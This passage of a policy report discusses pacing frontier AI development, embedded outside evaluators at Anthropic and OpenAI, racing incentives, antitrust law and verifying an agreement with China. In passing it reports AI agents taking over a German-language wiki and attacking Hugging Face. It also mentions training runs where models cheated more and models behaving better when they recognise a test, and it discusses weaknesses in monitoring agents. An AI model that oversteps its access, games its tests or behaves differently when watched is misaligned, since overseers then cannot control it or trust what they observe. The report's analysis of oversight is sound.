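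Companies could avoid guessing by tying their pace to a past year's, for example by promising to improve no faster than they did in 2025. Most supporters of pacing don't seem to want that. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who signed the July statement. Ball wrote that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it.

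This is a coherent wish, but it makes the baseline a forecast, and forecasts differ enormously. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond extended the trend in release dates and got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he was not sure that a daily release made any sense. A company releasing a model every week would be slow by that trend, but someone who expects progress to level off would say it was racing. The choice of baseline also matters for Amodei's hope of an "extra year or two". If companies avoided a future acceleration but did not return to an earlier speed, researchers would only keep some of the time they already expected to have.

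### Too vague to break

Leicht writes of pacing that "no one knows what that means". Until that changes, he argues, opponents will accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters will claim benefits it wouldn't bring. According to thezvi in *Being Against Handoverism*, one supporter, Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks that keeping humans in control would require a cap on the rate of progress but doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

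The usual reply is that agreement on the general aim has to come first and the details will follow. This is partly right, since governments seldom write technical rules before they are persuaded they need them, and the July statement was explicitly a request for tools that don't exist. By the end of November, there were also proposals specific enough for a company to violate. If the law required a 60-day wait, a company that used its new model to improve the next one after 20 days would break the law, regardless of how fast it otherwise moved.

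A fixed number of days still leaves room for interpretation. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that under the 14-day rule Anthropic decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. The two overlap a good deal, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. It also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its delayed training run, so outsiders can't confirm that the run is late. Embedded evaluators could confirm it if they saw the company's plans early enough. The objection seems right about Altman's wording and about a single delay announced after the fact, but it is much weaker against a waiting period that begins on a recorded date.

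### Too little

Other critics understand what pacing means but think it falls far short. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, called the July statement "softpedaling". He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

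The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further, writing in August that it was not rational for anyone to be doing capabilities research at a frontier company. He rejected the common view that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the others do. He argued that if the danger is great enough, a company gains by stopping even if nobody joins it, and its stopping makes it easier for the next company to stop. His argument depends on how likely disaster is, so it has little force for someone who puts the risk from the next generation of models at one in ten thousand.

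Sanders argued in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that their companies had already promised to stop. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In 2025 OpenAI said that if a model reached a "critical" level of capability, it would halt further development until strong safeguards were in place, and Meta made a similar promise. Sanders wrote that the time to stop had come. But each company had kept the right to judge when its condition was met, so he could only insist that they judge differently. A demand to stop "until it is safe" can be as vague as a demand for pacing unless someone specifies what evidence would be enough and who decides.

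In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi pointed out that the first reason disappears if China stops too, and wanted Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. The other two reasons suggest he would not. Leicht objects to a pause because a country that halts might have to resume later from a worse position.

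In practice, pacing and stopping can turn into each other. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's written hope that "voluntary slowdowns" will become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established". The effect of such a bar depends on how high it is. If companies can meet it with a few months of extra work, they are pacing, but if none of them can meet it, they all have to stop until one can. Amodei's proposal to let the authorities block a model with inadequate safeguards would work in the same way. He and Irving might both accept such a rule and still disagree about whether today's companies could meet it.

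## Outside evaluators inside the companies

If a rule lets a company continue only when its safeguards are good enough, someone has to check those safeguards. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to do this. By early December 2026, Anthropic had given a team from METR access close to an employee's. OpenAI had promised to do the same, but its agreements with four outside groups were narrower.

### What the evaluators are for

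Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release, without the lasting, employee-like access that Amodei proposed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. A misaligned model can do harm while its developer uses it internally, long before release. Much also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which testers can't learn from the model alone. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

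A one-off review or paid audit can look beyond the model, but it usually covers an agreed subject and ends with a report. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and the company answered more than two dozen of their questions, but they were reviewing only one section of one document. An embedded evaluator stays on and can follow up on problems nobody thought to include in the agreement. A government inspector can do this too, but has a legal right to enter, demand records and punish violations, while an embedded evaluator has only the rights the company grants.

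Amodei gave evaluators three tasks. The first is to verify that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build more capable ones. This is a broader role than the one in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes outside assessments as tests of models that help confirm safety claims. The second is to report incidents. An evaluator might have told the public sooner about the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. The third is to help assess the alignment of training methods as well as finished models. An evaluator following OpenAI's training might have noticed that complex cheating was becoming more frequent before July's test began.

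### Where the comparison with banks fails

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners there to catch dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

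The biggest difference is that bank examiners have legal authority. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and the examiners' agency can order the bank to change its practices, while Anthropic and OpenAI invite their evaluators and decide how much to show them. Bank examiners also work from detailed rules on matters such as how much capital a bank must hold. AI companies are subject to few comparable rules, and there is no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

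Bank regulators also send far more people than METR sent to Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs preferred METR's team of six to no team at all, but wrote that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes his comparison with large banks, which have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience behind them.

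METR can publish its findings, which may give evaluators one advantage over American bank examiners, who generally keep theirs confidential. Legal powers also do not guarantee that supervisors will act. In its review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### Anthropic's evaluators and the $1 billion

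On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as a partner for embedded evaluation, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two firms "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. The combined total of at least $2 billion is expected investment, not the price of Accenture's services. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, but neither company stated the fee.

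METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much closer to what Amodei had described. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly disagree with a removal, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

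NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though some material may be removed and they can challenge the removals. METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

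Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Although Anthropic announced Accenture first, METR was therefore the first evaluator to get the access that Amodei had promised.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that examines the internal workings of AI models. The table compares their terms at OpenAI with those of METR and SecureBio at Anthropic.

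| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
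| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can remove confidential information; Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can remove non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
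| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, with a further assessment planned for early 2027. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed in October.

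The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Checking this was the first of Amodei's three tasks. thezvi welcomed the evaluators and their work but concluded that the program did not fulfill Altman's pledge.

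OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company told NPR it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Starting small is a reasonable way to test security arrangements. But Altman promised in September to do the same as Anthropic, and OpenAI has not yet done so. By November, METR had far broader access at Anthropic than any evaluator had at OpenAI.

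### Seeing enough and understanding it

The check works only if evaluators have access to the right information, the skill to understand it, independence from the company and freedom to publish, and if their findings have consequences.

The warnings OpenAI missed before the July attack show why evaluators' access to people and messages matters. An evaluator who saw only the training records and the staff OpenAI had approved might never have heard of the 4 July outage, while one who could read the staff's discussion of it might have connected it to the agents' message board.

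Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people and can request official confirmation of what they learn informally. That helps evaluators who already know whom to ask, but is less useful to an employee who has noticed a problem and doesn't want managers to know who reported it.

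METR has shown that it has the skills for some of this work. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to METR. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, after the review of the July attack, Ryan Greenblatt acknowledged a lack of good methods for overseeing many agents that work together.

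The volume of records makes this worse. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records each week. If METR's six people did nothing but read a random sample of them, at 20 records each per working day, they would read 600 a week. Even if they recognized every problem they saw, they would need about five weeks for a 95% chance of finding a serious problem that appeared in one record in 1,000, and almost ten years if it appeared in one in 100,000. Six people can do useful work by choosing where to look, but they can't read enough to rule out a rare problem.

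### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to speak to them. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the July attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI fired him in person over how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. The researchers' open letter describes how he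 removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. Its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, which they said employees did every day. Their note, printed in full in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also renewed the commitment to embed outside evaluators.

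Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not said what the breach was, and an employer may have good reasons to keep the details private. The researchers can't rebut an accusation they say nobody explained to them, but they have an interest in how the public sees their dismissal. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observed that most outside commentators believed the researchers and that OpenAI's staff had not commented. Neither fact is strong evidence, since few of the commentators knew what had happened and current staff had reason to stay quiet.

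OpenAI says it fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the company accused the three of sharing it with an outside safety organization. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for doing safety work. An employee who believes either account has a reason to say less to an evaluator. OpenAI could make employees less afraid to talk by giving them written rules on what they may share and telling anyone it accuses exactly which rule they broke.

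### Money and personal ties

An evaluator that depends on a company has a reason to judge it leniently. On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers published minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, and the number of signatures later passed 200. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on their findings.

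Accenture does not seem to meet the condition about other business. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore earns money by helping customers adopt the product it evaluates. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a weaker standard, which excludes evaluators that hold Anthropic's shares or depend on the company. Accenture might meet that standard because it is large enough to do without Anthropic. In the long run, Anthropic wants pooled or government funding to replace direct payment of evaluators.

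Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an inspector. It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and The Information reported that OpenAI had recently considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, though the refusal may show that Goodfire values its independence.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence, more because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff than because of its funding. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, to which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister.

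METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. This answers a charge about money, but not one about friendship or shared beliefs. METR's record is a better defense, since it has publicly criticized two of Anthropic's risk reports, which an evaluator trying to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have done.

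Few people know how to test a frontier model for deception, and many of them have worked with, studied with or married people at the companies. Excluding them all would leave evaluators who are independent but easy to fool. Accenture has fewer of these ties than the specialists who have them, but a larger commercial interest. Using both may be better than trusting either alone, as long as both can publish their findings.

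An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs the company's permission to return. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it must approve Transluce's staff and decides on Transluce's requests for more access. If a government or an independent fund chose the evaluators, a company could not replace a critical one with a friendlier one.

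### Who controls the report

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial freedom before negotiating the details. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as of 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

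Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve full reports, only to remove confidential information. Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. A short delay makes sense if a finding would help hackers, but an open-ended one would let the company decide when the public learns about a problem.

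Companies have real secrets to protect, and an evaluator could take them to a rival. But the same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, after Anthropic made cuts to METR's October study of research speed, readers could check little of the evidence behind the study's conclusion.

Transluce's terms would have caused a larger problem in July, because they prevent it from publishing results about models used only inside OpenAI, which would have included the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce could have reported its findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive them unredacted, but not to the public. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo negotiated the right to explain its limits publicly, which at least lets readers see that something is missing.

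### After a bad finding

Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. None of the announced agreements gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release. Anthropic said it would keep training and releasing frontier models while evaluators worked, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up did not oblige the company to do anything.

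Publication can still have indirect consequences, because customers, lawmakers and courts may act on what they read. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can impose penalties, though usually long after the event. Amodei proposed in November that Congress require embedded evaluators by law, which would at least stop a company from sending them away. For now, the evaluators rely on the companies' own promises, including one that six companies made to the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

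### Following a rule and going slowly enough

An evaluator with good access could fairly easily check whether Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait, though this would not show that 14 days was long enough. If a model was ready on 1 March, the evaluator could search computer records to see whether anyone used it for capabilities research before 15 March. Some projects would be hard to classify, but the evaluator could publish the disputed cases.

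Suppose a stricter rule allowed one new generation of models every six months. Evaluators could confirm from a company's records that it had followed the rule, but nobody knows whether six months is the right interval. If researchers needed nine months to find and fix the dangerous failures in each generation, they would fall another three months behind every time. If they needed only four, the rule would delay each generation by two months for little benefit. The right interval also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is a question for the public and its representatives.

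Evaluators can sometimes show that a company is going too fast without knowing the ideal pace. For example, they might find that it started training a new model before fixing a serious fault in the last one. But if they find no such fault, there may be none, or they may have missed it.

Embedded evaluators also see only the company they are in. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it keeps its embedded team at Anthropic separate even from its other researchers who work with that company. The companies have also discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one of them from working at another at the same time. These precautions protect trade secrets, but they make it harder to tell whether AI development has slowed across the leading companies.

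## Agreement among rival companies and governments

An evaluator inside a company can confirm that the company has slowed down, but its managers will still worry about what their rivals are doing. Amodei therefore wants joint limits on pace. But an agreement among American companies might break competition law, and the United States might lose its lead under an agreement that left out China. Even if an agreement is legal and everyone wants it, each party may do better by breaking it.

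### Why each company may race

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If they make the same choice, each earns $10 billion. If one races alone, it earns $16 billion and the other earns $4 billion. Racing also risks a disaster that would cost each company $50 billion, no matter which of them caused it. The chance of disaster is 8% if one company races and 10% if both do. The table shows what each company can expect to earn, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the expected cost of disaster.

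| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| A races | A 12, B 0 | A 5, B 5 |

A earns more by racing whether B slows down (12 instead of 10) or races (5 instead of nothing), so A races. B reasons the same way, and this prisoner's dilemma leaves each with 5 when both could have had 10.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes the same pressure on real companies. Each week a company waits, a rival can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. That protects OpenAI from getting the zero in the table, but it also means that one company's weak safeguards can lead others to weaken theirs.

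Two rival companies may both cut corners even when both would be better off working safely, and even when each risks only its own earnings. In a game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from earlier work by Domingos and Han, two companies compete for a prize of 100 over an average of nine rounds. The company that makes the most progress wins the prize, and they split it if they tie. In each round, a company that cuts corners earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against a careless one, while a safe company earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against a careless one. A company that cuts corners also risks losing everything it has earned. If a company that always cuts corners beats a safe one to the prize, then in a race of average length both would be better off if both were safe once that risk passed about 13%. But each would still cut corners against a safe rival until the risk reached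 51%, and against a careless rival until it reached 92%.

### What would make an agreement hold

In the table, a company gains $2 billion by cheating while its rival keeps its word, so an expected penalty above $2 billion removes the temptation. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the fine has to exceed $4 billion. If they catch a tenth of it, the fine has to exceed $20 billion. A company that expects its rival to cheat is harder to deter, because slowing down would cost it $5 billion. The fine would then have to exceed $10 billion if inspectors catch half of all cheating, or $50 billion if they catch a tenth. Better verification therefore allows smaller fines, but verification without penalties doesn't reduce the incentive to cheat.

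If nobody can impose a fine, the rival can retaliate by racing too. Suppose the table shows earnings per quarter. A cheating company gains $2 billion a quarter until its rival finds out, then loses $5 billion a quarter because both are racing. If the rival finds out after one quarter, the cheating company loses its whole gain in the next. If the rival takes two years to find out, the cheating company gains $16 billion, which would take four quarters of open racing to lose. But a two-year head start in AI might decide the race before the rival can retaliate.

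Companies are also more likely to keep an agreement if they think a disaster would cost them more. If they thought it would cost each of them $100 billion, a company racing alone would expect $8 billion, less than the $10 billion it could have if both slowed down. Both would then keep an agreement they trusted. Each would still race if it expected the other to, because one company's racing already creates most of the danger. A company would slow down regardless of what its rival did only if a disaster would cost each company more than $300 billion. Geoffrey Irving's argument that a company should stop even if nobody joins it applies in that case.

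However, a company can't lose more than it owns, and most of the harm from a large disaster would fall on other people. Racing will therefore look safer to the company than it is for the public, which is a reason for a government to set the penalties.

### A model of two states

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that if one country alone stops building superintelligence, it gives its rivals the advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, tests whether racing is always in a state's interest. In its model, two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. A state that races gets there sooner, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

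The outcome depends on four parameters. The capability gap is how far ahead the leading state is. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. C is the harm each state suffers if control is lost, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unpredictable the race is. The less certain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence, the less a lead guarantees victory.

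Let r be the 15% risk, and let q be the chance that the other state would win if both made the same choice. A state does best by pausing alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

and by pausing while its rival races if

C ≥ ((1 − r) × W / r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

These conditions produce four outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it. The table applies the formulas to a winner-take-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

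| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even chances) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 0.2 (leader has an 88% chance) | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

If the states are level and both think losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good, they are in Trust, and an agreement could work if each could verify that the other was keeping it. If one state is well ahead, the same belief puts them in Subversion, because the leader will probably win without taking the risk and the other state has little chance unless it races. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 makes pausing easier. Level states then enter Trust when they think losing control would be 0.8 times as bad as winning would be good, and Safe Harmony when they think it would be 5.9 times as bad. Doubling the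 uncertainty makes pausing easier still, with thresholds of 0.8 and 2.2.

The model shows that racing is not always the rational choice, but its numbers depend heavily on the 15% risk. A government that thought racing gave it the same extra speed with only a 1% risk would pause alongside an equal rival only if losing control were about 38 times as bad as winning was good. The states in the model also choose only once, between racing and stopping. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. They suggest adding a third option, continuing with more attention to safety, which they expect to be rational only in very specific circumstances. That option is close to the pacing Amodei wants, so the model's results are more relevant to a full pause than to his main proposal.

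They conclude that a pause may be closer than people assume because people expect more harm from losing control of AI than they once did. As evidence, they cite open letters, safety summits, new government institutes and a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity. These show growing concern among researchers and the American public, but they are much weaker evidence of what Donald Trump and Xi Jinping believe, whose governments would have to sign an agreement.

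### When slowing down together is illegal

Competition law deliberately keeps companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Two airlines might both earn more if they agreed to cut flights and raise fares. The law forbids such agreements so that the airlines keep undercutting each other, which benefits passengers. An agreement between AI companies to slow down has the same structure, even if its purpose is to protect the public.

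In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of their effects. Courts judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A bare agreement between competitors to limit output is illegal per se, and a promise to develop AI more slowly could count as a limit on output.

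Such an agreement may break antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement to pace AI development would rest on a similar argument. Holland & Knight think companies would face much less legal risk if they paid for safety research together and each set its own timetable, but the companies would still be racing each other.

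Amodei acknowledged the problem in a footnote and suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Amodei wanted the waiver to let rival companies discuss joint limits on pace. One example is a checkpoint that would require a developer to obtain a safety certification before going further if its model turned out to be able to escape ordinary containment.

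The president can't provide a complete antitrust waiver alone. Federal officials can promise not to sue, but state attorneys general and private companies still could, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Only Congress can rule out such suits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk for companies that do research together, which is different from agreeing to do less research.

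Some lawyers doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law already distinguishes genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion. It probably does when companies share test results or warn one another about an attack, but a joint limit on how good their products may become is much riskier. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

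The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would create a cartel, because only large, established companies could afford to meet the rules. Whether pacing would have that effect depends on the rule. If every company could double the size of its training runs each year, a company whose runs were ten times as large as a rival's would keep that lead. Smaller companies could catch up if the rule set the same maximum for everyone. A committee of the largest companies would therefore have a reason to prefer the first rule. An antitrust exemption would be less dangerous if it covered only named safety measures, banned any discussion of prices or customers, required a government official to attend meetings, and expired after a year or two.

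Regulation would mostly avoid the problem, because companies would not need an agreement with one another if Congress set a limit. The law would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary agreement, which is why Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI.

### Four levels of agreement with China

Amodei's third step is an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China's. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* describes four possible levels of agreement, starting with the most achievable. At the first, both countries would ban particular uses of AI, such as helping to make biological weapons. At the second, they would test each other's models for acute dangers before release, and at the third, they would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. At the fourth, they would pause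 AI development, which Amodei considers unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The lowest level is the easiest to agree on, since neither government wants terrorists to have a new plague, but it may be hard to verify. Most countries banned biological weapons in a 1972 convention that had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran an enormous weapons program for years. A ban on using AI to design such weapons would be at least as hard to check, because a state could do the work on its own computers.

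ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* makes a narrower proposal, aimed at private buyers. Both governments could require companies that make DNA to order to check each order against a list of known pathogens. Anyone who designs a dangerous virus on a computer still has to obtain its genetic material, often from one of these companies. China has about 34% of the world's providers, so a rule that applied only in the United States would leave buyers many other suppliers. In June, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis supported mandatory screening in the United States. Screening would cost AI companies almost nothing and would not slow AI development, and inspectors could check compliance by placing test orders.

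Mutual testing would be partly possible even without an agreement, because anyone can download and test China's open-weight models after their release. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Testing before release requires more trust, because each country would show its rival an unfinished product and might reveal the product's weaknesses to the rival's hackers.

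### What an outsider can count

Amodei compares a limit on recursive self-improvement to SALT, the American–Soviet talks on nuclear arms. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each country could count the other's silos by satellite, and both promised not to hide them. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites cannot measure the speed of AI research. A data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

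The column's other example is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect those tests from a distance but could not reliably detect underground tests, so the treaty allowed underground tests and both superpowers continued them. SALT had a similar gap. It limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile.

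An AI treaty could limit things that outsiders can observe, such as large data centers, their electricity use and purchases of advanced chips. But limiting chips would not by itself limit the speed of AI development. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a foreign government that only counted chips would have missed it. AI researchers can also find methods that need fewer chips, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each launcher.

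Inspectors inside the companies could learn much more. One precedent is a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant for 13 years and checked what left it. Models are harder to track than missiles, because a company can copy a model to another building in minutes, while a missile has to leave the factory on a truck or a train. Even METR, working from Anthropic's internal data, could estimate the company's speedup only roughly, and a Chinese inspector would presumably get less cooperation.

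A waiting period would be easier to verify than the speed of development, because an inspector could check it against a company's computer records. But someone who can read those records can also learn how the model works, and Amodei wants to protect American companies from that kind of theft. The two countries would need a way to confirm the dates without revealing the research, and a way to find any data centers that the other had not declared. Until they can do both, the comparison with SALT doesn't work for the third level of agreement.

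A full pause would be just as hard to verify if companies kept serving customers, because the data centers would stay on. Outsiders could confirm a pause much more easily if both countries switched off their largest data centers, but then people would lose the AI they already use.

### Keeping the lead while asking for a deal

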